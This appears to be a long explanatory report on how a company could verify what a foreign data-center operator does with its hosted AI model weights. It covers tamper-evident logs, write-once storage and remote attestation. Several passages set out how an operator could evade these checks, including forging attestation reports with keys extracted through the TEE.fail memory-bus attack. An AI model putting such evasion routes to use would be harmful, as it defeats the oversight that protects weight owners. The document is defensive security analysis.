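The web already uses tree-based logs on a large scale. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that they have reached the right website. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, the companies that issue certificates enter them in public logs. Anyone can search these logs for certificates that shouldn't exist, and the logs provided the evidence that Symantec had issued some. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt, a promise to add the certificate to the tree, typically within 24 hours.

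Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used automated proof software to determine when the system can identify whoever misbehaved. They found that this normally requires an honest log. Checking receipts against the log removes that requirement, but comparing checkpoints does not. If a log leaves out the same entry for everyone, all the checkpoints agree, and only someone with a receipt can show that the entry is missing.

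The company could demand receipts for events it reports itself, such as its own engineers' remote logins. But nobody outside the building would have a receipt for the case being opened at 2:10, because only the operator's staff knew about it.

Comparing checkpoints also takes time. *Fortress* (2026) describes the guarantee in existing systems as eventual detection, which depends on either a trusted public bulletin board or an exchange between users outside the system. It proposes using people's existing contacts instead. The outsiders in a data center contract are few and know each other, so they could exchange checkpoints every hour, though an hour may be long enough to copy the weights.

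### Custos and Nitro

Two research systems show how much overhead tamper-evident logging adds on a working server. The older, Custos (2020), relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that shields code and data from the machine's own operating system and administrators. *CUSTOS*, by Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, describes how the server passes each log entry into this protected area, which adds it to a running hash. When an auditor sends a challenge, the protected area signs the hash with a key that never leaves the area. Signing only when challenged is much faster than signing every entry.

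The auditors can be other servers on the same network. They challenge each other at random and keep copies of the logs they receive. In tests, Custos slowed programs by 1 to 7 percent compared with ordinary Linux logging and added less than 3 percent to network traffic.

The team tested whether the system would catch an intruder by replaying a recorded attack on one of 100 cloud machines. Each machine challenged four others every ten seconds. The intruder gained root access and erased the logs, and an audit detected this three seconds later. By then, other machines had copies of all but the last two seconds of the logs, but the missing entries included those showing how the intruder had gained root. The test covered only one attack scenario, and the cloud machines only simulated the protected hardware, which Amazon didn't offer at the time.

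Custos can't distinguish a crash from an intruder killing the logging program. Both raise an alarm, and someone has to investigate. Paccagnella and colleagues suggest checking other evidence, such as readings from the power supply equipment. The company would face the same problem with a server that dropped off the network at 2:10, and the operator would control most of the other evidence.

Auditing between servers also assumes that an intruder controls only some of them. If 50 of 100 possible auditors are working for the intruder, and each block of the log goes to four, the chance that all four are corrupt is

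(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) ≈ 6 percent

In a hosted cluster, the operator may control all 100, and the chance is then 100 percent. The company would need to run at least one auditor itself, outside the facility.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer system, Nitro, which needs no special hardware. Linux usually puts new log entries in a queue before protecting them, so a fast intruder can gain root and alter them while they wait. Nitro is designed to prevent this by tagging each entry inside the kernel at the moment of the event. Each processor core has its own key, so the cores don't have to wait for each other. Nitro also periodically saves an encrypted copy of the combined tag. Auditors can use these copies to find where alterations begin, but an intruder can't decrypt them to disguise a shortened log.

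In stress tests, Nitro lost at most about 2 percent of log data, while QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31 and 98 percent. Nitro's overhead in these tests was 10 to 25 times lower than that of earlier systems. In simulations of two attacks, each run 20 times, Nitro detected the altered logs every time and correctly identified the entries that were still intact.

The design's security proof already implied the perfect detection score, so the test mainly confirmed that the software worked as intended. The data-loss figures are probably more useful to a buyer, because a log that loses most of its entries on a busy night is poor evidence, however well it protects the rest.

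### A host that is dishonest from the start

Forward-secure logs, including Nitro, depend on the machine being trustworthy until an intruder takes it over. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after that point, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes.

The host operator has controlled the machine since installation, so it doesn't need to take it over. It can copy *A*(0) before the first entry, so erasing the key afterward doesn't protect the log from the operator. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever keeps the log is dishonest, which fits the Abu Dhabi case much better. But they also assume that whoever submits an entry is honest at that moment, and at the Abu Dhabi site the operator both submits the entries and keeps the log.

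The operator could try to hide the opened case in several ways, and the defenses do well against some of them.

| What the operator does | Forward-secure keys | Checkpoints held outside | Checkpoints that outsiders compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the log the next morning | No protection if it kept an early key | Detected, if a checkpoint already covers the entry | Detected, if a checkpoint already covers the entry |
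| Keeps two versions from 2:10 onward | No protection | Not detected | Detected |
| Records a false cable repair at 2:10 | No protection | Not detected | Not detected |
| Records nothing at 2:10 | No protection | Not detected | Not detected |

In the last two cases, every hash, tag and proof is correct, and the log is an unaltered copy of what the operator chose to write.

Tamper-evident logs are still of some use against a dishonest host. With frequent checkpoints, the operator has to commit to its entries within minutes, before it knows what the company will ask or what other evidence will turn up. If a camera image emerges on Tuesday, the operator can't change the log on Wednesday to fit it. It can still prepare false entries in advance, though, as it could with the badge log.

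Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly record each other's latest log hashes in their own logs, so that nobody can rewrite one log without rewriting the others. This adds little protection if the operator runs every machine, but it would add more if the badge server had to exchange hashes with a machine that the company controlled.

Recording nothing is the hardest case, because no check works without a record. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that gives AI agents permission to act only after it has safely stored a record of the decision. A door could similarly stay locked until the company's server confirmed that it had received the entry. However, the operator would have trouble accepting this for fire exits, and could probably still open the door with a mechanical key.

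### A key the host cannot read

A false entry would be harder to write if the operator couldn't use the log's signing key. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built such a log for AI services that handle private data. The AI model runs in one trusted execution environment and the log in another. The log's environment generates the signing key and never releases it, so the provider can't sign entries directly. Users can also check remotely which software each environment has loaded.

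That software does not let any of a user's data leave the protected environment until the log has recorded exactly what is leaving, who will receive it and why, and has confirmed that the entry is stored. On a server with an Nvidia H100 chip, this added 0.44 percent to the time an AI agent took to complete its tasks.

Even with the key protected, a provider could run two logs with the same approved software, write entries to one and show users the other. Both logs would pass every check. Shiina and colleagues therefore have users confirm, before they send any data, that the AI service is tied to a particular log key. Users later accept only records that trace back to that key.

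The system still depends on the chip, its manufacturer and the people who reviewed the software, and on nobody extracting the key from the hardware. It doesn't guarantee that the records will be available, because the provider can destroy them. The user then sees an error that may look like accidental data loss.

For the California company, the benefit depends on where an event happens. If the weights are readable only inside the protected environment, the software there can block their release until it receives confirmation of a log entry. The operator can't skip that step without breaking into the hardware.

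The protected environment, however, can detect an opened case only through a switch, and the operator can disconnect the switch or send a false signal. The logging system Custos has the same weakness. Its key stays inside protected hardware, but Paccagnella and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full control of the machine can still choose which events reach the log. The signature therefore proves only that the hardware received the entry.

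If the operator erases entry 3, the company can prove that something is missing, but even a perfectly protected key can't restore the entry, and the company may never find out what it contained. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing the deletion requires storage hardware that cannot overwrite its contents.

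## Write-once storage

No cryptographic method can stop the operator from deleting the 2:10 entry. To prevent deletion, Schneier and Kelsey point to storage that can't be erased, such as a recordable CD, a write-once disk or a paper printout.

Write-once storage prevents records from being altered or deleted, either for a set period or permanently. Engineers often call it WORM, for "write once, read many." Stockbrokers had asked their regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which electronic systems they could use for records they must keep. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) distinguished write-once storage from tamper evidence. It ruled out systems that only take a fingerprint of each record, because a fingerprint reveals a change without preserving the original.

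Write-once storage in the operator's building mainly makes it hard for a rogue administrator, or an operator who later regrets an honest entry, to remove it. Like a tamper-evident log, the storage does nothing about false or missing entries, and the operator can still lose the device. If the California company keeps the storage somewhere else, the operator can't reach it, but it still holds only what the operator sent.

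### Discs and printouts

A printer is the simplest write-once device. While tracking an intruder through a US laboratory's computers in the 1980s, the astronomer Cliff Stoll attached one to a networked computer so that the intruder could not erase the log. Printing is practical for a badge system with 500 entries a day, which would fill about ten pages. It is impractical for a busy server, which can make 200,000 audit entries in a second, or 4,000 pages.

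Discs and paper have no clock or password that someone could tamper with or steal, but the operator can burn a second disc without the 2:10 entry and throw the first one away. The SEC's rule at the time required brokers to give each disc a serial number and a date. That helps only if someone outside the facility knows which numbers to expect, so the company could supply numbered blank discs itself or keep a checkpoint of what each disc contains.

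### Storage appliances

Most write-once storage in data centers now consists of ordinary rewritable disks with software that blocks erasure before a set date. The SEC accepted this design in 2003, provided that the controls were built into the system and nobody could turn them off.

Vendors usually offer a strict mode and a lenient one. On NetApp storage appliances, the strict mode, Compliance, prevents anyone from destroying a locked volume before its retention term ends. The lenient mode, Enterprise, lets administrators delete locked files and wipe the disks. An operator could truthfully describe either mode as write-once, so the company needs to ask which one the operator uses.

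The lock ends on a date, so anyone who can move the clock forward can end it early. NetApp's appliances therefore keep a separate clock for retention. An administrator sets it from the machine's ordinary clock and can't reset it while locked volumes exist (NetApp's *Configure SnapLock*, 2026). The retention clock stops during power cuts (NetApp's *Why is there a time difference between system clock and SnapLock Compliance Clock*), so it falls behind and the locks last longer. On Dell's equivalent, even the root user can't adjust the retention clock by hand (Dell's *System clock and compliance clock*).

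The weak point is when the administrator starts the clock. If the clock is set a year ahead, a file locked until a fixed date unlocks a year early. The operator could also set it a week behind and fill a new appliance with a rewritten log whose lock dates look a week old. The company can guard against this by watching the setup, recording the serial number and keeping its own checkpoints.

The SEC thought it prudent for records without a stated retention term to stay locked permanently. NetApp's current software instead gives them a default term equal to the minimum term, which is zero unless someone changes it.

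People can also destroy locked data by attacking the layers beneath the lock. In *Data Immutability* (2023), the Dell engineers Yallapragada and Rath list the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines, the program that starts the machine, and the remote management interface as layers an attacker could use. They suggest disconnecting the management interface from the network, so that an attacker has to be physically present. This works well against a ransomware gang abroad, but the host operator's staff are already in the building and could also shred the disks.

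Yallapragada and Rath also recommend dual sign-on, which requires both a system administrator and a security officer for sensitive changes. The two would be different people in the same organization, so dual sign-on has the same weakness as two-person entry at a door unless the company appoints the security officer. Even then, the operator could destroy the appliance.

### Cloud object locks

Cloud providers offer a similar lock on uploaded files, which they call objects. Amazon Web Services' *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can delete a file before its lock expires, and the web console uses that permission by default. In compliance mode, nobody with access to the account, including its root user, can delete the file early or shorten the lock. The only way to delete the file before the lock expires is to delete the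 whole account.

Other providers make it harder to delete locked files by deleting the project or account that holds them. Google Cloud blocks deletion of the project with a lien, but a user can remove the lien first. Microsoft's cloud blocks deletion of a storage account while any container in it has a locked retention policy, according to Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*. An unlocked policy gives no protection against deletion, so a contract that requires only a "policy" does not guarantee that protection.

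AWS's lock protects one version of a file, but anyone with permission to upload can add another version under the same name. The original is kept, but a request for the file by name returns the replacement. An ordinary delete request also hides the locked file, by adding a marker in front of it. The company should therefore ask for every version of each log.

| Form | Who holds the device | Which clock ends the protection | Who controls the account | Who can destroy or swap the whole unit |
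|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc or printout at the site | Operator | None | No account | Operator |
| Appliance at the site | Operator | The appliance's, which the operator starts | Operator | Operator |
| Cloud lock in the operator's account | Cloud provider | The provider's | Operator | Provider, and on some services the operator |
| Cloud lock in the company's account | Cloud provider | The provider's | Company | Provider, and on some services the company |

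The last arrangement is the best of the four if the operator has permission only to add files. However, the published rules describe what customers can do, but the provider's staff still run the machines and the clock. The company should choose a storage provider with no ties to the host. If the Abu Dhabi site belongs to an American cloud company, that rules out the American company as the provider.

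Someone also has to choose how long the lock lasts. The dispute at the US labor board was still open more than a year after the events, and by then an operator with a one-year lock could have deleted its logs without breaking any rule. Long locks are cheap for badge logs but expensive for video, since a year of footage from 500 cameras would take about 7.8 petabytes. One compromise is to lock all footage briefly and extend the lock for any night in dispute. In compliance mode, AWS lets users lengthen a lock but not shorten it. AWS also offers an open-ended legal hold, but any user with the right permission can lift it.

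### What the SEC accepts

Vendors often measure their locks against the SEC's Rule 17a-4, which governs how US brokers keep records. From 1997, the rule required brokers with electronic records to use only write-once storage. The SEC added an alternative in October 2022. Its *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that a broker may now use a system that allows changes and deletions if the system keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of them and can re-create the original record. Many brokers could meet this standard with the systems they already used for business.

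The amendment suits brokers better than it would suit a host operator. A system that allows records to be deleted but is supposed to preserve the originals depends on its operator to keep the audit trail intact. The SEC can examine and punish brokers, whereas a weight owner can rely only on its contract with the host.

The SEC also used to require brokers to engage a third party that could download their records and would promise to supply them to regulators. Since 2023, it has let one of the broker's own executives make that promise instead. The California company would do better with the older arrangement, because an executive in Abu Dhabi answers to the same management as the log administrator.

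The rule's terms for cloud storage are a more useful model. A cloud provider can file a simplified undertaking not to impede regulators' access, but only if the broker can reach its own records without the provider's help, including help with transferring or decrypting them. A hosting contract could give the company the same kind of direct access to the locked logs.

Rule 17a-4 also depends on Rule 17a-3, which lists the records that brokers must make, such as order tickets and ledgers. A hosting contract likewise needs a list of events that must be recorded, including every opening of a server case.

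### The interval before protection

A record is unprotected from the time of the event until the storage locks it. NetApp's appliances can lock a file automatically, but only after it has gone unchanged for a period that the administrator sets, which must be at least five minutes. A log that gains an entry every minute is therefore never locked automatically while it is in use. If the server starts a new log file each hour, an entry made at 2:10 can be edited until about 3:05, even with the five-minute setting.

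Some systems shorten this interval by locking each addition as it arrives. Microsoft's service, for example, has a setting that allows additions to locked files. But the server may still hold entries in memory before sending them. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado) reports that audit systems typically collect entries for tens of seconds, and that an attacker can tamper with those entries within a few hundred milliseconds of starting an attack.

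Sending each entry immediately would close the interval, but small messages are slow. On one fast connection that Ahmad and colleagues tested, large messages moved data 78 times faster than small ones. A server that waited for storage at every event would get little work done.

### HardLog

HardLog, which Ahmad and colleagues built in 2022, pauses the server only for the events that matter most. It stores the log on a separate audit device, a small computer that has its own disk and plugs into the server. The device appends new entries and never overwrites old ones. Only a remote administrator with the right cryptographic key can delete entries to free space.

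The server's software treats eleven kinds of request to the kernel as critical, including starting a program and changing permissions, because attackers usually need one of them to take control. When a program makes such a request, the server sends the device all waiting log entries, including the one for this request, and lets the program proceed only after the device confirms receipt. The device confirms once the entries are in its memory, so the design requires backup power to save them to disk if someone cuts the supply.

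Another 33 kinds of request, such as reading a file or sending data over a network, go ahead immediately. Their entries reach the device within a delay of at most

*d* = 2*t* + *c*

where *t* is the time needed to send a full buffer of waiting entries and *c* is a small constant. The factor of two covers an entry that arrives just after the server has started sending the previous batch. With a 1-megabyte buffer, *t* was about 6 milliseconds, and the longest delay was under 15 milliseconds in 1,000 runs of a test that flooded the server with events. A 10-megabyte buffer raised it to 83 milliseconds.

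At the Abu Dhabi site, HardLog wouldn't stop a thief from reading the weights, because it doesn't treat reading a file as a critical event. But it would move the record of the read out of the server's reach 15 milliseconds later.

Across eight common programs, HardLog slowed the server by an average of 6.3 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for Linux's standard audit system, which doesn't protect its logs. The slowdown varied widely between programs. Redis, a database that makes many small reads and writes, ran 48 percent slower with HardLog and 64 percent slower with the standard system. The prototype device cost $120 in retail parts, so equipping 2,000 servers would cost $240,000, which is little compared with the price of the servers.

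Ahmad and colleagues also tested a commercial write-once USB drive, which took 128 milliseconds to accept a megabyte, compared with 6 milliseconds for their own device. Such drives need replacing when full, and a remote administrator can't confirm that a log came from the drive, because the server's own operating system has to read it out. HardLog's device encrypts its replies for the administrator, so the server can block but not alter them. A day's log of about 1 gigabyte was reduced to 30 megabytes for transmission.

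Later work has partly moved away from this approach. Zhao and colleagues, who built Nitro in 2025, argue that HardLog and a similar system, OmniLog, are impractical for cloud computing because they need special hardware. They also object that such systems must store each entry before the server can proceed. That objection is too harsh on HardLog, which makes the server wait only at critical events. In their tests on everyday programs, Nitro was 2 to 10 times more efficient than the other logging systems. But Nitro can only reveal a deletion, not prevent it, so an intruder who erases the local log before a copy leaves the server can still destroy the evidence.

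The hardware objection is weaker for a company that rents a whole cluster and can negotiate what goes into it. The company could also hold the deletion key, so nobody in Abu Dhabi could erase the device with a command.

HardLog has a bigger obstacle: like forward-secure logs, it assumes an honestly configured server. It also excludes physical attacks. The company will notice if the operator's staff unplug the device, because it will stop answering. But if they start the server with an altered kernel, the device will keep answering normally and store an incomplete log. To rule that out, the company has to know what software the server was running when it made the log.

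## What a remote attestation report states

Remote attestation lets someone check what software a distant machine has loaded by requesting a report signed by a chip inside that machine. The report can show whether a server in Abu Dhabi started with the kernel a California company expects or with an altered one that leaves events out of the log.

### One challenge and its answer

The company, as the verifier, sends the server a nonce. A security processor inside the chip signs the nonce together with a measurement, a hash of the software the machine has loaded. The server returns the signed report over the operator's network, so the operator can block or delay it but can't alter it undetected.

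The company then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches a trusted reference, and that the nonce is fresh (Bicakci, 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*).

The signature check follows a chain of certificates. AMD's root key signs a key for each family of server processors, that key signs a certificate for each chip, and the chip signs the report. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) advise verifiers to keep their own copy of the root key, because someone on the network could otherwise substitute a fake. They also advise checking AMD's list of revoked certificates and rejecting old firmware with known flaws.

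Checking the measurement is harder, because the company has to know the expected hash beforehand. It can calculate that hash from software it built itself, but only if it can reproduce the build byte for byte, since a different timestamp in one file changes the hash. A match identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If someone had put a backdoor into the company's own build, the measurement would still match.

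A genuine report can also describe an unprotected machine. AMD's report includes the machine's settings, such as whether it allows a debugging mode that lets the host read protected memory. A company that verified only the signature would miss an unsafe setting.

### Measured boot

A server starts in stages, each of which loads the next. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a protected register. On many servers this register sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Software can't write a value of its choice to the register. It can only extend the register by this rule:

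*R*(new) = H(*R*(old), measurement)

Restarting the machine sets the register back to its starting value.

In this example, H is the same simplified function as in the hash chain. It multiplies the old value by 31, adds the new number and keeps the last three digits. The expected kernel has the measurement 777, and an altered one has 900.

| Stage | Measurement | Register with the expected kernel | Register with the altered kernel |
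|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 000 | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 305 | 077 | 077 |
| Kernel | 777 or 900 | 164 | 287 |

The altered kernel can't keep its hash out of the register, because the boot loader adds the hash before the kernel runs. The kernel can extend the register further, but with a real hash function nobody knows a practical way to get from 287 back to 164. The operator could recompute an ordinary hash chain on its own server, but the chip holds the register's current value and provides no way to rewind it.

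This protection depends on the first piece of code, which nothing else measures. Anyone who can replace that code can make it send the register any hashes they like.

A register value of 287 shows that something is different but not what. Each stage therefore also writes the name and hash of the next one to a boot log, an ordinary file that can be stored on the operator's disk. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes how a verifier checks such a log by running the listed hashes through the extend rule and comparing the result with the value the chip signed.

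If the operator edits the log so that the kernel's hash reads 777, the calculation gives 164, but the signed register still contains 287. If the operator deletes the log instead, the company can't explain the register value and should reject the machine. If the log matches the register, the company can compare each entry with its references to see which component changed. The cause is often a routine firmware update.

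Linux can keep extending the register after startup by adding a hash when it launches a program. The resulting list is the closest measured boot comes to an activity log, but it normally omits times and records a program only the first time it runs. If a technician copied the weights with a standard tool that the server had already used that day, the list would not change.

### The chain inside an AI server

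Measured boot covers the operator's software on the server. To avoid depending on that software, a weight owner can run its model in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment large enough for a whole operating system. Recent AMD and Intel server processors encrypt the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software cannot read. The operator still starts the virtual machine and can stop it at any time.

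AMD's processor measures the virtual machine one page of memory at a time as the host loads it, updating a digest with each page. Each new digest is a hash of the previous digest and the page's contents, address and permissions, so loading the same pages in a different order gives a different digest. In a typical setup, the final digest covers the firmware, the kernel, its settings and the initial startup files. It doesn't cover files that the virtual machine later reads from a disk or downloads. The company can close much of this gap by having the measured software check later files against hashes in the original image.

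The GPUs make their own reports. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the process on Nvidia's H100. The same steps apply to the newer Blackwell generation, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Each GPU has a secret fused into it at the factory. The GPU derives its signing key from that secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware yields a different key.

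Software inside the confidential virtual machine verifies the GPU's chain of five certificates, which ends at Nvidia's root, and uses an Nvidia service to check whether any of them has been revoked. The GPU then signs a report with 64 measurement records, which include hashes of its firmware and configuration. The software compares these records with a signed list of permitted values from Nvidia. If they match, the software can let the GPU start work.

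Since this check happens inside the server, the company also needs the processor's report as evidence that the checking software is genuine. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) includes the GPU's result in the evidence that the processor signs. An AMD report has 64 bytes for data that the virtual machine chooses, which is enough for a single hash covering the company's nonce, all the GPU reports and the public key of the connection to California. The company can use this hash to confirm that it is talking to the virtual machine it has just checked.

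In eight-GPU servers from the generation before Blackwell, traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, was unencrypted even in the confidential mode. Blackwell servers encrypt this traffic for up to eight GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Both generations also encrypt data passing between the processor and the GPUs. A training run that uses 2,000 such servers still needs a separate check of each one, plus software to encrypt the traffic between them.

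*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports tests of an eight-GPU Blackwell server on which the operator's Fabric Manager program sets up the switches that carry NVLink traffic. A tenant could verify the processor, the GPUs and the health of the links from the attestation evidence, but not which Fabric Manager had run or how the switches were set to route traffic. The tenant has to take the operator's word for the switch configuration, though encryption should limit what a wrong route exposes.

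Operators have little reason to reject confidential mode as too slow for running models, but some reason to reject it for training, where losing 10 percent of a large cluster's performance is expensive. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured performance losses of 1 to 3 percent for running well-configured models and 10 to 13 percent for training on eight GPUs. Yin and Wang found losses of 13 to 27 percent when running models, though changing one software setting recovered 57 percent of the loss in one test.

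### What a valid report leaves open

Even if every check succeeds at nine in the morning after the 2:10 outage, the report adds little about the night.

| Question | What the valid report contributes |
|---|---|
| Who stood at the rack? | Nothing, because the chips have no way to detect people |
| Where is the server? | Nothing |
| What happened since the previous report? | At most a list of software loaded since the last restart |
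| What did unmeasured parts do, such as the management controller or a network card? | Nothing |
| What did other machines do? | Nothing, if nobody challenged them |

GPU attestation doesn't indicate where a machine physically is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Proving location takes separate evidence. This gap is easy to overlook because a chip's identity seems to imply a place.

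The nonce shows that the signature is fresh, but the measurement may be much older. According to the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a device may sign values long after generating them, and its state may change immediately after it signs. A server that started in March would report in December on the software it loaded in March. If an intruder took over the running kernel in June without loading anything that the machine measures, the December report would look the same.

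Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that GPUs in confidential mode block the server's management controller from reaching tenant data. This limits the harm a compromised controller can do, but the GPU's report does not show what software the controller runs or whether someone used it to cut the power at 2:10.

An access log lists events, whereas an attestation report describes the state of a machine. If a technician opened the case, photographed the circuit board and closed it again, the measured software would not change, and the next report would match the previous one except for the nonce and signature. The report would omit the technician's actions without anyone having forged or suppressed anything, because attestation does not cover them.

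A report can, however, make a history written by measured software more credible. If the report shows that the expected logging program is loaded and includes the program's public key, the company has good reason to trust signed entries about events inside the virtual machine. The private AI service that Shiina and colleagues built works this way.

### Turning reports into a record

Attestation is "typically a one-time startup event", according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. That suits a customer who only wants to check a machine before sending it secrets. A company that wants a record of the machine over time has to request new reports repeatedly and know which machines to request them from.

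A valid signature from Nvidia hardware doesn't show that the GPU is one the company rents, so the company needs an inventory of every chip. The IETF gives the similar example of an organization that wants to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. For a cluster of 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each, the inventory must list 16,000 GPU identities, plus those of the processors. The company should compare that list with the vendor's shipping records, because the operator could leave machines off its own list.

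Some configurations would make the inventory impossible. AMD lets cloud providers sign reports with an alternative key that doesn't reveal which chip produced them, and some providers prefer this key because it keeps outsiders from identifying individual chips. The contract should require reports that identify the chip.

A chip vendor or government would be more interested in the chips that never respond to attestation requests. Nvidia's staff could not see into Megaspeed's closed boxes, but with an inventory, each chip in a box would show up as not responding, and the owner would have to explain why. A server missing from the inventory would still go unnoticed. A response also shows only that someone can reach the chip, not where the chip is, because messages can be relayed through another building.

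Repeated challenges also narrow down when something changed. If a server reports old firmware at 2:00 and new firmware at 3:00, someone updated it in that hour. How often the company should send challenges depends on the shortest event it wants to catch. Suppose a server is off for *d* minutes at a random time, and the company sends a challenge every *T* minutes, with *T* longer than *d*. The chance that a challenge falls within the outage is *d*/*T*. For a forty-minute outage and hourly challenges, that is 67 percent.

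But an operator that knows the schedule can fit the outage between two challenges, which reduces the chance to zero. If the company instead sends challenges at random times, on average one every *T* minutes, the chance that all of them miss the outage is

e^(−*d*/*T*)

This is 51 percent with one challenge an hour and 2 percent with one every ten minutes. An AMD report is about a kilobyte, so asking more often adds little data traffic.

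A missed challenge means the company received no acceptable answer in time. The operator may have unplugged the server, which attestation doesn't prevent, but the cause can also be innocent. For example, Intel's service for checking processor and GPU evidence together depends on Nvidia's service for the GPU part. If Nvidia's service is slow, the nonce can expire before the check finishes.

An answer can also fail verification for a harmless reason. In an advisory, Nvidia warned that repairs to the memory of certain Hopper GPUs changed their measurements and could cause attestation to fail with some driver versions. If each of 16,000 GPUs answers correctly 99.9 percent of the time, about 16 will miss or fail each round. One failure isn't proof of tampering, so the company should challenge those GPUs again at once, withhold new secrets from any that still don't answer correctly, and ask the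 operator for an explanation.

### Powered off between two honest reports

Suppose the server in Abu Dhabi answers an hourly challenge at 2:00, is shut down for maintenance at 2:10, restarts at 2:50 and answers the next challenge at 3:00. Both reports are accurate and contain the same measurement. If the company compares only the measurements, it will conclude that the server ran without interruption.

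A verifier can at least detect a restart between two reports if the virtual machine creates a new key pair each time it starts and includes a hash of the public key in every report. The private key exists only in protected memory, and the keys that protect this memory are destroyed when the virtual machine shuts down. A different public key in the later report therefore shows that the virtual machine restarted, even if no challenge fell within the outage. A TPM also includes a count of restarts in its signed reports. If the count rose by two, somebody may have started the server with other software in between, although a technician testing a repair might also restart it twice.

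What someone could do in those forty minutes depends on how the company set up the server. If its disks are encrypted and the company releases the key only to a virtual machine that has passed attestation, copying the disks is of little use. If someone swapped in a different GPU, the inventory would show it, because the new GPU would have a different identity.

Adding hardware is a bigger danger. Somebody could attach a device to the wires between the processor and its memory, then restart the server with the expected software. AMD's newer firmware checks for one kind of memory tampering at startup and includes the result in the report, but AMD's design still relies on whoever houses the machine, in this case the host operator, not to carry out invasive physical attacks.

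The safest policy is to treat every restart like the arrival of a new machine and withhold the key to the weights until someone has accounted for the outage. That might mean reviewing the camera footage, checking a seal on the case or sending someone to look inside. If each of 2,000 servers restarts once a month, the company will have to review about 67 restarts a day, so it will probably rely on seals and footage for most of them and inspect a random sample. If a review misses a device that helped someone extract the chip's signing key during the outage, every later report from that server could be worthless.

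## False attestation by whoever holds the machine

In September and October 2025, researchers showed that someone with access to a server's circuit board can extract such a signing key with cheap equipment. Whoever has the key can sign a report about any software, even software that isn't running anywhere. The forged report passes all of the company's checks because its signature traces back to the manufacturer, it contains the measurement the company expects, and it includes the fresh nonce, which the forger receives before signing.

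### Same data, same ciphertext

When an Intel or AMD server processor encrypts protected memory, the ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the memory address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this a major root cause of the recent attacks.

Suppose a program repeatedly stores yes-or-no answers at one memory address, and the encryption always turns "yes" into 83 and "no" into 17 there. Someone watching the wires between processor and memory sees 83, 17, 17, 83. They can't decrypt these values, but once they learn one answer from another source, they can work out the rest.

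A signing program processes its private key in small pieces, each with only a few possible values. An observer who knows which encrypted value stands for which piece can recover the key without breaking the cipher. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation to do this.

This method works less well on the weights, because the cipher encrypts blocks of 16 bytes and a block of weights could hold any of 2¹²⁸ values, too many to list. A thief would do better to steal the signing key and use a false report to obtain the weights.

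Intel's earlier design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, which prevented this kind of matching, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped that variation on servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte.

### TEE.fail

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone watching the memory wires can learn how a program uses its memory from the unencrypted addresses alone. Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail, which also relies on watching the memory wires, in October 2025 and published it at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They cite the 2020 paper for an estimate that the equipment costs about $170,000, but they built their own from secondhand parts for under $1,000 and think a hobbyist could do the same.

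The team took attestation keys from Intel machines with all their security updates and Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". With such a key they could sign any report for SGX, Intel's technology for shielding a single program, or TDX, its technology for shielding a whole virtual machine. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

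Chuang and colleagues also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. Nvidia's signature was genuine, but the attack broke the link between the GPU's report and the processor's. The processor's report normally authenticates the software that checks the GPU, so an attacker who can forge it can attach any GPU's report. The team demonstrated this with a programming tool and a chat interface for a language model, both of which passed Nvidia's check while running without hardware protection.

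At the Abu Dhabi site, the operator could use a stolen signing key to imitate one of the company's confidential virtual machines. The company would send a nonce, receive a valid attestation report, and release the key that decrypts the weights to a program whose memory the operator can read. The chip inventory wouldn't expose this, because the signing key came from a server on the list. The operator would need to attack only one of the 2,000 servers if that server receives the whole model, or one for each part if the company divides the model among several servers.

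The operator might not need an outage to steal the signing key. The key belongs to the machine, not the tenant, so the operator could extract it before the company rents the server. The company could then account for every minute between 2:10 and 2:50 and still be receiving false reports.

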